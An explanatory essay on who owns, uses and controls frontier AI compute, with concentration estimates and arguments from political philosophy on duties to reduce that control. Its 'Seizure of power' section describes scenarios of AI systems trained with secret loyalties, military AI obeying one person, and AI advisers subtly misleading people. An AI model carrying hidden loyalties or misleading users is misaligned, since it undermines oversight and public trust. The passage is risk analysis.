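# Duties to reduce concentrated control over frontier AI compute under non-ideal conditions

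## AI computing power, who holds it, and what non-ideal conditions are

Compute is the specialised chips, data centres and electric power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A few companies, most of them American, own most of it. Frontier developers, which train the most capable models, use a growing share. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Control over compute is concentrated when few actors can decide who gets large amounts of it and on what terms.

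The largest states and the companies that hold frontier AI compute could do a good deal to reduce concentrated control over it. Smaller states, public bodies, universities, smaller firms, employees and citizens cannot change the overall distribution alone, though each may affect part of it or influence someone who can. What duties, if any, these actors have when more powerful ones fail to act is a question for non-ideal theory, a branch of political philosophy. Answering it requires facts about who controls compute, and the situation is more complicated than a few firms owning all of it.

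### Chips, data centres and power

A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and running the finished model takes about two per weight for every token it processes. A model with twice the weights and twice the training text therefore takes four times as much computation to train. According to the statistics publisher Our World in Data, the amount of training computation behind notable models has multiplied by about 4.3 every year since 2010. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

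Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute exists and who has it. At peak speed, one H100 would need some 15,000 years for a calculation the size of Astra's training, and a hundred thousand would need about eight weeks. In practice it would take longer, because real training runs fall well short of peak speed.

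Even so, developers use most of their compute for things other than training their models. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, recorded in August 2026, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that developers had so far typically used 50% of their compute for research experiments, 10% for developing the actual models and 40% for inference, which means running models for users. A developer with ten times a rival's compute can therefore try many more ideas and serve many more customers, as well as train a bigger model.

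*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the policy think tank IAPS, divides chip production into design, fabrication and packaging. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are the largest designers. Fabrication, the printing of circuits on silicon wafers, happens almost entirely at one Taiwanese company, TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds, using mirrors from Carl Zeiss in Germany. Patel expects about 100 of these machines in 2030 under the supply chain's current plans.

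Each AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it and a packaging process that joins the two, and these are the inputs in shortest supply. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and of the main packaging process in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. A newcomer with a good chip design and a slot at a factory could still fail because it couldn't get memory. Epoch AI reports that all three major memory suppliers are effectively sold out and expects the bottleneck to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three, and for its lithography machines.

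Manufacturers then build the packaged chips into servers for data centres, which draw roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside them. OpenAI's fleet reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million average American homes. Buildings and power plants take longer to obtain than chips, so companies must order them years ahead.

The last link is cloud rental. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent out compute, as do newer specialists, called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave. According to Patel, cloud companies sign customers for most capacity well before it exists, then use those commitments to borrow the money to build it. This favours customers that lenders trust to keep paying for years, and few universities can make a credible commitment of that kind for a hundred megawatts.

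### Owning chips, using them, and deciding who gets them

When people say that a company "has" a certain amount of compute, they may mean that it owns the chips, uses them, or can decide who gets them.

Ownership is the best documented of these. Epoch AI began publishing its estimates in April 2026, with *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same rated 8-bit speed. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest hyperscalers (companies with very large fleets of data centres), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The group's newsletter gave lower figures for the same finding, about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%. Epoch AI found that Google owned the most, thanks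 to chips it designed itself.

These numbers are approximate. Rated speed is an imperfect guide to useful work, and the data leave out smuggled chips and cover some owners poorly. Epoch AI also assigns ownership informally, so a site with outside investors may be listed under the technology company alone.

Compute use looks quite different from ownership, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use by five developers at the end of 2025. The last two columns below are calculated from its medians and are used later in the concentration index.

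| Developer | Median use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

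The ranges are wide because much of the evidence is indirect or incomplete. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, which Epoch AI converted into chips, and a second method based on reported cloud spending gave nearly the same answer (1.64 million). For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity. For DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, outsiders do not know how the parent company divides its chips between frontier AI, advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers. DeepMind could easily have as much computing power as OpenAI, or more, despite its lower estimate.

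The December 2025 numbers are quickly going out of date, though newer figures don't yet replace them. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and related infrastructure, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and its spending is growing faster than OpenAI's. In the same quarter, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than OpenAI was using in total nine months earlier.

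Nobody publishes a figure for the power to decide, and neither of the other two measures is a very good substitute. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a large data centre in Memphis, and Anthropic as its user. SpaceXAI made one large decision when it leased out the site, but Anthropic decides what the chips do for as long as the lease runs. In another deal, Epoch AI reports, investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to finance more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Whoever owns that equipment has an even smaller role than SpaceXAI, with little left to decide until the lease ends.

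A company's models can also run on chips the company does not control. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, using perhaps up to a quarter as many chips as OpenAI itself had, and OpenAI probably could not have switched those chips to research.

Companies with chips not yet committed by contract have the most choice over how computing power is used. Google can give its capacity to DeepMind, to its search and advertising business, or to paying customers, including Anthropic, which competes with DeepMind. Patel singles out Meta and SpaceX as companies that build before finding a customer and can later choose between using the compute and selling it at a high price. Uncommitted capacity would probably be the best single measure of concentrated control. Without that measure, shares of ownership and use can serve only as evidence about control.

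### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration adds up the shares of the largest few owners, as in "five companies own 71%." It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether the five companies are similar in size or one is far larger than the other four.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index deals with this by squaring each share before adding:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

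With shares in per cent, the sum of their squares is 100² = 10,000 for a monopoly and 100 for a hundred equal firms. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if this sum is above 1,800. For the five developers in the table, it is about 2,220.

The figure of 2,220 is weak evidence of concentration, because five equal firms would score 2,000 whatever their size, so nearly all of it comes from having picked five firms. Uncertainty in the estimates makes little difference. With DeepMind at the top of its range and the others at their medians, the index rises only to about 2,450. Leaving out all other users matters much more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) takes 16 million H100-equivalents as its reference estimate of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. The five developers' shares of that total range from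 about 4% to 11%, and together they contribute only about 325 points to the index. Other users would add more, but nobody has a breakdown of them.

For owners, the index is at least roughly 1,160. Epoch AI puts Google at about a quarter of the world total and Meta at about a tenth, which leaves 36 of the five companies' combined 71 points for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Even if those three held equal shares, the index would come to about 1,160 before counting any other owner. Because the index is 2,220 for frontier developers, above 325 for all users and above 1,160 for all owners, anyone who quotes an index for compute should say which group it covers.

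The index also treats firms as separate even when one rents computing power from the other, as Anthropic does from Google, and it covers only one stage of the supply chain at a time. One company fabricates almost all AI chips, so the index for that stage would be close to 10,000.

### Whether concentration is rising

Ownership of AI computing power became more concentrated through 2024 and 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a similar shift over a longer period, with companies rapidly expanding their share of total AI supercomputer performance while the share held by governments and universities shrank.

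Nvidia's 2026 sales offer some evidence against concentration. The venture investor Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, counts $47.5 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in quarterly data-centre sales as going to buyers other than hyperscalers. That is 44%, after a peak of 45% the quarter before. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Nvidia's sales exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and the neoclouds among the other buyers rent much of what they buy to the same few developers. Some developers are also starting to buy their own chips, and Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, says that the labs are becoming hyperscalers. Ownership could spread to a few more companies even as use of the chips becomes more concentrated.

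Use was still fairly dispersed at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five developers together probably had less than half of the world's operational compute, with OpenAI and Anthropic at 15–20% between them. The rest ran recommender systems (the software that picks what appears in a social media feed), smaller developers' models, models that anyone can download, and AI for images, video and biology. But OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If two developers start with a combined 20% share and these growth rates continue, their share after *t* years is 20% × (4/3)ᵗ. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. Epoch AI calls this calculation naïve, and the trend can't continue indefinitely. Once the developers have taken up the available compute, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds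 more. To keep quadrupling each year, they would need world spending on AI infrastructure, already near $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

Patel expects the spare capacity to run out sooner. He forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will take about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40–50% in 2027, and that by late 2028 they will control most of the world's usable computing power. He argues that they can outbid everyone because they earn far more from each megawatt than it costs to rent, with Anthropic earning as much as $50 million per megawatt against a rental cost of $10–15 million.

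By his figures, the two companies began 2026 with just under 4 gigawatts and should end it with a little over 10. If they take 45% of the 50 gigawatts he expects the world to add in 2027, they will have about 33. To reach even 80 or 90 by the end of 2028, they would need 70–80% of that year's additions, which would give them about two-fifths of a world total of more than 200. With only half of that year's additions, they would have about a third of the electrical power. He predicts that they will hold a majority of computing power because newer chips do several times more work per watt, and the two companies would have a disproportionate share of those chips.

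Patel himself doubts that the market could supply 70–80% near present prices, or that Google, Meta and Amazon would agree to sell so much. He adds that rules preventing developers from releasing their best models would cut the revenue that funds their bids for compute. He also counts the compute Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's models as Anthropic's, which raises the total. His forecast and Epoch AI's calculation both rely on the same short period of growth at two companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates. The leading developers' share seems likely to rise through 2027, since much of the increase is already under contract. They could hold a majority by 2028, but that is much less certain.

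### Where the compute is

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself, and the remaining 18% or so in all other countries combined. Patel recalls a smaller gap in 2022, when the United States was adding 45–50% of new compute and China 30–35%. He attributes the change to American export controls and the greater willingness of American investors to fund start-ups. The gap is wider still among the largest data centers, where China has three of the top 60, according to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*.

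Location, like ownership, should not be treated as control. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and look for each country's place in it. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam's companies hold one, while its territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link by itself shows that the government controls anything. A state may, for example, host a huge data centre and have no say over who uses it.

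### Non-ideal conditions

John Rawls introduced the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Ideal theory describes what a just society would look like under two assumptions. The first is strict compliance, meaning that everyone acts justly and does their part in upholding just institutions. The second is favourable circumstances, meaning that history and poverty do not stand in the way. Non-ideal theory drops these assumptions. One part of it covers partial compliance, where some people do not do what justice requires. Rawls's examples include punishment, just war and civil disobedience. The other part covers natural limits and historical accidents that may be no one's fault. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he added that non-ideal theory is a search for steps that are morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work.

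Later writers used "ideal" and "non-ideal" in so many senses that they were often arguing about different things. Laura Valentini's *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012) sorts these uses into three contrasts. The first is Rawls's contrast between full and partial compliance. The second is between utopian and realistic theory, which differ over how far facts about feasibility should limit what principles require. The third is between end-state theory, which describes the just society to aim for, and transitional theory, which asks how to make things better from here. A theory can be ideal in one sense and non-ideal in another, for example by describing a fully just end state while making very realistic assumptions about human nature.

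All three apply to compute, though not equally firmly.

Suppose a hyperscaler reserves its chips for its own laboratory and a rich state declines to fund any public compute (compute that a public body owns or funds and allocates by public rules). Their choices make conditions non-ideal in the compliance sense only if justice required them to act otherwise. Someone therefore has to show that concentrated control wrongs somebody before calling the present distribution a case of partial compliance.

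Unfavourable circumstances, the other half of Rawls's non-ideal theory, are easier to establish. With memory sold out and one company making nearly all the chips, even a perfectly just allocator in 2026 would have to turn down most requests. People caused some of this scarcity and can relieve some of it, because it depends partly on how many factories companies chose to build and who reserved their output first.

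There is agreement that five companies owned about 71% of compute at the end of 2025, but disagreement about how to use that fact in an argument. A proposal for governing AI can treat this concentration as a limit and design rules around it, or it can aim to change it. Choosing realistic over utopian theory, in Valentini's sense, doesn't settle which approach to take, because some actors may be able to change existing conditions that others can't.

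The transitional sense fits most plainly. People don't agree on what a just distribution of compute would be, and those arguing about it mostly want to know what to do next. Some of the options conflict. A university can rent chips from a hyperscaler, which gives its researchers access this year but adds to the hyperscaler's revenue, or it can wait for a public machine and leave them with nothing in the meantime. Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that one can rank two such options without knowing what perfect justice would be. Rawls's defenders reply that unless we know what perfect justice would be, a step that looks like progress may lead away from it. This reply has some force for compute, since a cheap long lease can improve access now but make independence harder later.

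Two questions follow. The first is whether anyone has a duty to reduce concentrated control over compute, and what actors with limited power owe when more powerful actors do not do their share. The second is whether a proposal may treat today's inequality in access as fixed, and whether the answer depends on who makes the proposal and what they could do about the inequality.

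## Reasons to reduce concentrated control over compute

Concentrated control over compute may be wrong or dangerous for four main reasons. It may leave people at the mercy of whoever controls the chips, give a few companies too much influence over public decisions, deny other people a fair share of what AI produces, or allow a small group to seize power. These concerns call for different remedies. Cheap and reliable AI services might resolve the concern about fair shares, but they would do little to prevent a coup.

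### Domination

Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that goes back to ancient Rome, holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only if the master lets him. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has done much to revive this idea, writes in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that one agent dominates another in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire people for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like at election time. On Pettit's account, these employees are not free, because they speak only by permission.

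Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies this idea to social media and advertising algorithms, which companies can use to influence how people think and vote without having to answer to them. Hamilton borrows a line from Pettit: freedom requires open doors, but also that "there be no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without cost. Neither writer discusses compute, but the argument carries over fairly directly:

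1. One agent dominates another if it can interfere at will in choices that matter to the other's life.
2. Researchers, firms, public services and whole countries increasingly need compute, or AI services that run on it, for choices of this kind.
3. A few holders of compute can cut off or reprice that access more or less at will.
4. Those holders therefore dominate the people who depend on them, even if they treat them well.

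The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, an essay on AI infrastructure and global justice, gives an example of concentrated control in a related industry. Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and Elon Musk has said the country's front line would collapse if he turned it off. The US government has reportedly used this dependence as leverage in negotiations.

Cloud companies can object that they have no such power over their customers, since courts enforce their contracts and a badly treated customer can go to a competitor. Pettit would take this objection seriously, because he thinks people need adequate protection against interference, not perfect protection. His test is whether they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A university with a three-year contract and several other suppliers to choose from probably passes.

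But a contract protects the university only until it expires, and other suppliers help only if they have spare capacity. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), two researchers estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. They warn that the two figures are hard to compare directly, but if the estimates are even roughly right, a supplier that drops a customer loses very little, since others are waiting. Switching may also leave the university dependent on the same company because, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, several competing models may run on one company's cloud or chips.

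The argument is weaker for people who have never had access. A company that cuts off a hospital removes an option the hospital relied on, but it doesn't obviously interfere with anyone by declining a new customer.

Pettit also thinks domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects the basic liberties, which are the choices people need in order to live well in their society, such as communicating, moving house, making contracts and obtaining material resources. The list changes with technology. Training a frontier model isn't on it, but using AI for ordinary work might be before long. And he accepts that the domination of a group matters only because of its effect on the group's members. A start-up that can't rent ten thousand chips therefore has a weak complaint, much weaker than that of patients whose health service could lose its computer systems overnight.

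The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks Pettit has identified the wrong problem. For Kolodny, the central wrong is subordination, which means standing below another person in a social hierarchy. Only human beings can stand in this relation, so he calls it a kind of category mistake to say that someone ranks below a collective body. On this view, Amazon's power over a laboratory isn't subordination, whereas Pettit allows that a company can dominate people. The disagreement matters less where one person controls the company. Furendal notes in *Collective ownership of AI* (2024) that Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's controlling shareholder, chair and chief executive.

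Domination persists even when a compute supplier charges low prices and treats its customers well, because it can stop doing so. Having several independent suppliers with spare capacity would end the domination, or at least greatly reduce it. So would a legal right of access that the supplier could not withdraw or reprice without justifying the change to an outside body. Such a right disperses control without changing ownership, because the supplier no longer decides alone who gets compute and on what terms.

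### Political equality

Companies that hold a lot of compute may also gain power over governments. Markus Furendal, a political scientist at Stockholm University, argues that this is the best reason for bringing AI companies under some form of collective ownership. He starts from the democratic ideal that citizens should decide together how to organise their society. Concentrated wealth gives its owners influence that other citizens lack over those decisions. Some of this influence is visible, as when AI companies lobby for weaker rules. The rest is structural. Governments that want investment and jobs rule out some policies before anyone proposes them, because companies could go elsewhere. AI could make the companies that own it much richer, which would increase both kinds of influence.

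Furendal argues that the usual remedies may not work. Taxing the companies and sharing out the proceeds would leave their power over decisions in place. Regulation could work for a while, but sufficiently powerful companies could undermine it. Changing who owns the companies would include elected representatives in their most important decisions.

Data centres illustrate structural power because regions compete to attract them. Marciniak observes that a few very large customers can shape an electricity network's plans while remaining free to choose among jurisdictions. In parts of London where data centres compete for grid capacity, shortages have delayed new housing. Yet governments can evidently still set terms. Ireland's regulator has adopted a new policy on connecting data centres to the grid, and Ohio has introduced special tariffs that shift more of the infrastructure risk onto them.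 Governments' bargaining position also improves once a company has built a data centre, because the company can't move it.

A problem for Furendal's argument is that if AI companies are too powerful for a government to regulate, they are presumably too powerful for it to take over. The best reply is that Furendal worries the companies could become too powerful, which leaves a period in which governments can still change who owns them. The argument then depends on a forecast of how powerful the companies will become, and on governments using their own power while they have it.

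A more familiar objection is that collective ownership would slow innovation. Furendal replies that private research already relies on publicly funded science, and that a project on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could compete for talented people. He adds that citizens should decide the right pace of progress. This last reply is reasonable but limited, because citizens who choose a slower pace would still miss some benefits of faster innovation.

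The remedies Furendal discusses include public funds that own shares in AI companies, public representatives on their boards, publicly provided AI services and, most radically, nationalisation. Not all of these would disperse control. A state that nationalised every data centre would hold more compute than any company does now, and he accepts that a small political elite could abuse collective ownership in a country without real democratic control. Breaking up private companies would not necessarily help either, since fifty companies with the same interests can lobby together. Political equality therefore requires public influence over the holders of compute more than it requires more holders.

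### Distributive and global justice

A third complaint is about who benefits from AI. Rawls thought that principles of justice apply above all to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions, because these affect people's lives so deeply. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that AI has become part of this structure, pointing to systems that help decide who gets bail, a loan or welfare payments. These systems profoundly affect people's prospects. They also influence whether inequalities build up until some people must accept whatever terms the rich and powerful offer.

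If this is right, AI has to meet Rawls's principles, including the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. Gabriel's standard requires an AI system to do as much for the worst-off as any alternative design would, rather than just leave them better off than they are today. Letting companies build what they like and redistributing the money afterwards isn't enough either, since some inequalities, especially in social standing, are easier to prevent than to compensate for.

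Gabriel does not discuss compute, so the argument needs another step. If AI services are part of the basic structure, justice also applies to the scarce input that determines who can provide and use them. This seems plausible, but it doesn't show that concentration is unjust. Large data centres may be cheaper to run than small ones, and five big owners might provide better and cheaper AI to poor people than fifty small ones. In that case the difference principle would support concentration, provided that poor people received the benefit. Nobody seems to have made the comparison that would settle this.

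Another argument, which Furendal considers, is that companies owe the public a share of the proceeds from AI because they train it on a common inheritance of text, images and other human work. Critics reply that data are non-rival, because one company's copying of a web page leaves the page there for everyone else. Chips are rival, since a chip that is busy with one company's job can't run another's, but nobody inherited them in common. The argument from data gives the public a claim to some of the money AI makes, but Furendal concludes that it does not require any change in who owns AI.

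Rawls did not extend the difference principle across borders, so the case for sharing compute between countries has to rest on something else. *Silicon Borders* draws on three philosophers:

- Aaron James holds that trade is just only if all participants get fair gains from it. A country that can't get chips or AI models on reasonable terms may lose out on those gains.
- Laura Valentini argues that the global economic system is coercive, and that people who treat others with equal respect must be able to justify such a system to everyone subject to it. The essay applies this to American limits on chip exports and to the terms that companies set for using their models.
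- Charles Beitz argues that economic interdependence brings duties of justice with it. On this view, countries should share essential resources fairly, and the essay suggests that AI infrastructure is becoming as essential as energy or trade routes.

The appeal to coercion is the most open to attack, since declining to sell something doesn't normally coerce anyone. But an export control forbids a willing American seller to deal with a willing foreign buyer, under threat of punishment. This reply doesn't work for a company that simply prefers other customers.

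The arguments from fair gains and interdependence depend on how much a country would gain. The essay accepts that prosperity comes mainly from good domestic institutions, and that access to AI is valuable mostly to countries that can use it well. Supporters of export controls argue that wide access would help hostile states, but this is a reason to restrict particular buyers and uses, not to keep every other country dependent.

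These arguments also fit poorly with a concern about concentrated ownership. Export controls would have the same effect if five hundred American companies owned the chips instead of five. The essay mostly criticises one state's power over other states and companies' power to decide whom they serve.

Fair access to services could meet much of this complaint. *Silicon Borders* describes AI infrastructure as close to a natural monopoly, an industry in which one large provider is cheaper than several. The usual remedy is to regulate the provider's prices and require it to serve everyone, without breaking it up. The description rests partly on the claim that serving one more user costs almost nothing. That was more plausible for short chats than it is for AI agents, which can work for hours, and the shortage of tokens suggests that the cost of serving users now matters considerably. Even so, a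 poor country that could buy good AI services at a fair price, with some assurance of supply, would have most of what it is owed under the argument from fair gains.

### Seizure of power

The last argument has much higher stakes. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar sets out how advanced AI could leave a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. (80,000 Hours is an organisation that gives career advice.) Her argument has roughly these steps:

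1. AI may soon do much of the work that now requires large numbers of people.
2. Anyone who wants to do something on a large scale today needs the cooperation of many people, and those people can refuse.
3. A small group with far more AI labour than anyone else would not need their cooperation.
4. Such a group might use its advantage to take power, and the result could be both terrible and very hard to reverse.

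The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants can leak a plan. AI systems doing the same work might do neither, depending on how their developers trained them.

Hadshar describes several ways this could happen. A head of government might have military AI systems trained to obey one person instead of the law. A developer might build secret loyalties into models that the army later buys. A company with a large lead in hacking could take over or disable a country's automated weapons. Other routes are slower. If AI companies paid most taxes, governments would have less reason to care about voters, and AI advisers could subtly mislead people in their makers' favour. She thinks these developments would be most dangerous in combination.

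The evidence is best for the claim that AI can speed up AI research, which is one way for a developer to get far ahead. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's progress in 2026 and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also found that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. None of this shows that one company will leave the others behind, since competitors can also use AI to speed up their research. Hadshar accepts that power might stay distributed by default.

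The harder objection is that several of her routes to power don't depend on having most of the compute. Even if a thousand companies owned the chips, a president whose army runs on obedient AI could stage a coup, and a single insider could plant a secret loyalty in an AI system.

Spreading control over compute could make attempts to seize power less likely to succeed. Hadshar notes that secret loyalties would be especially hard to detect if one company had much more sophisticated AI than everyone else. If several independent groups had comparable systems, they could inspect one another's models, defend networks and warn the public. A group's chance of success depends mostly on how its resources compare with those of everyone who might resist it. A company with a quarter of the world's compute has a third as much as everyone else combined, while a company with 80% has four times as much. On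 this argument, moving from five large holders to ten would help a little, but preventing any one of them from reaching 80% would help far more.

Hadshar's proposed remedies include building data centres in democracies outside the United States and giving several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors, access to the best systems when wider release would be unsafe. She also recommends safeguards that leave compute where it is, such as audits for secret loyalties and training AI to follow the law. Ordinary customer access offers much less protection, because a group about to seize power could cut off its customers' access. More government oversight, however, could make a takeover by officials easier.

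### Is compute what gives its holders power?

All four arguments assume that control over compute brings power over other people or over what AI produces. Two recent findings count against this.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have been about four months behind the best closed models on its index of capabilities. The average gap was eight points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Someone who can accept a four-month delay doesn't need permission from OpenAI or Anthropic to use a very good model.

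The other comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in December 2026 that a large part of the recent gains in capability had come from better algorithms, not only from more compute, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Ten thousand H100s running at peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about eight weeks. Real training would take longer, but ten thousand chips is less than a thousandth of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and many states could afford them. If ten thousand chips were all it took to build a frontier model, concentrated control over compute would matter much less than it appears to.

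But the final training run is only a small part of what a developer needs. Researchers have to discover the better algorithms first, and they do so by running experiments. McCandlish himself stressed that compute remains an important foundation for AI research and development. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

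With the same researchers, ten times as much compute would make progress about 2.8 times as fast. If AI systems do the research, however, compute also supplies the labour, and ten times as much of both would make progress ten times as fast. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions, but Tadepalli says that the main conclusion doesn't depend on them. After allowing for the extra research compute, Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with 80% in METR's estimate.

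Some algorithms also work best for those who already have a lot of compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a technique that might save only about 10% in a small training run but make a very large one four times as efficient. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises experiments in which two innovations of this kind accounted for 91% of total efficiency gains. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. The 91% is extrapolated to training runs of about 2 × 10²³ operations, far smaller than the largest runs of 2026, so it is suggestive at most.

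In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive that the length of task AI can complete should grow in proportion to the growth of compute. Their model assumes that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, and that software alone can't produce runaway improvement. It therefore can't settle whether algorithms could advance rapidly without more chips.

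Open-weight models don't remove the advantage of having more compute. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) observes that once people have the weights, compute and expertise become the limiting inputs. It treats the number of AI agents someone can run as a source of advantage separate from the quality of each agent. If a university with 1,000 H100s and a company with 1,743,000, OpenAI's estimated total at the end of 2025, both ran the same open model, the company could run about 1,700 times as many copies. More copies don't always bring proportionally better results, especially if they are all alike, but the difference could be enormous for tasks that divide easily, such as searching software for security flaws.

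Better algorithms don't close the gap between large and small holders of compute if everyone gets them, because they multiply what each chip can do. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier, so those with the most compute gained the most.

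The four-month lag also understates the gap because it compares only public models. Charts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model. And if progress is now twice as fast as before, a four-month lag represents as much progress as an eight-month lag did at the old pace.

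Cheap training and open models weaken some of the arguments much more than others. They most weaken the argument about fair shares, because what matters there is whether people have AI good enough for their purposes, and a model four months old usually is. They somewhat weaken the argument about domination. A customer with an open model can move it from one cloud company to another, so the model's developer no longer controls the customer's access, but the owner of the chips still does. They make little difference to the argument about political influence, because that influence comes from wealth and investment, whatever the source of a company's technical lead. They could even increase the risk of a seizure of power, if a large holder of compute can use every published improvement on a scale that nobody else can match.

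### How strong the reasons are

The argument from domination gives a solid but limited reason to act now. It doesn't depend on forecasts or on anyone behaving badly. It applies where people rely on compute for something important, can't easily switch suppliers, and have no one to appeal to if their supplier changes its mind. A growing number of people may be in this position, though most cloud customers probably aren't yet. The argument gives little support to companies that want to train their own frontier models.

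Political equality provides a moderate reason to reduce concentrated control over compute, though the same reason applies to other industries. Anyone who thinks that great wealth distorts democracy already has grounds to worry about banks and oil companies. Compute is distinctive because the sums involved are growing so quickly. The cases of Ireland and Ohio suggest that governments haven't lost control, so political equality is mainly a reason to keep that control while they have it.

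The complaint that AI's benefits are shared unfairly may have the widest appeal, since people who aren't republicans and don't expect a coup can still think that poor people and poor countries should benefit from AI. It is also the weakest reason to reduce concentration as such. A few large companies could resolve most of the complaint by serving everyone well and on fair terms, and dispersing the chips among fifty owners wouldn't resolve it if they served only rich customers.

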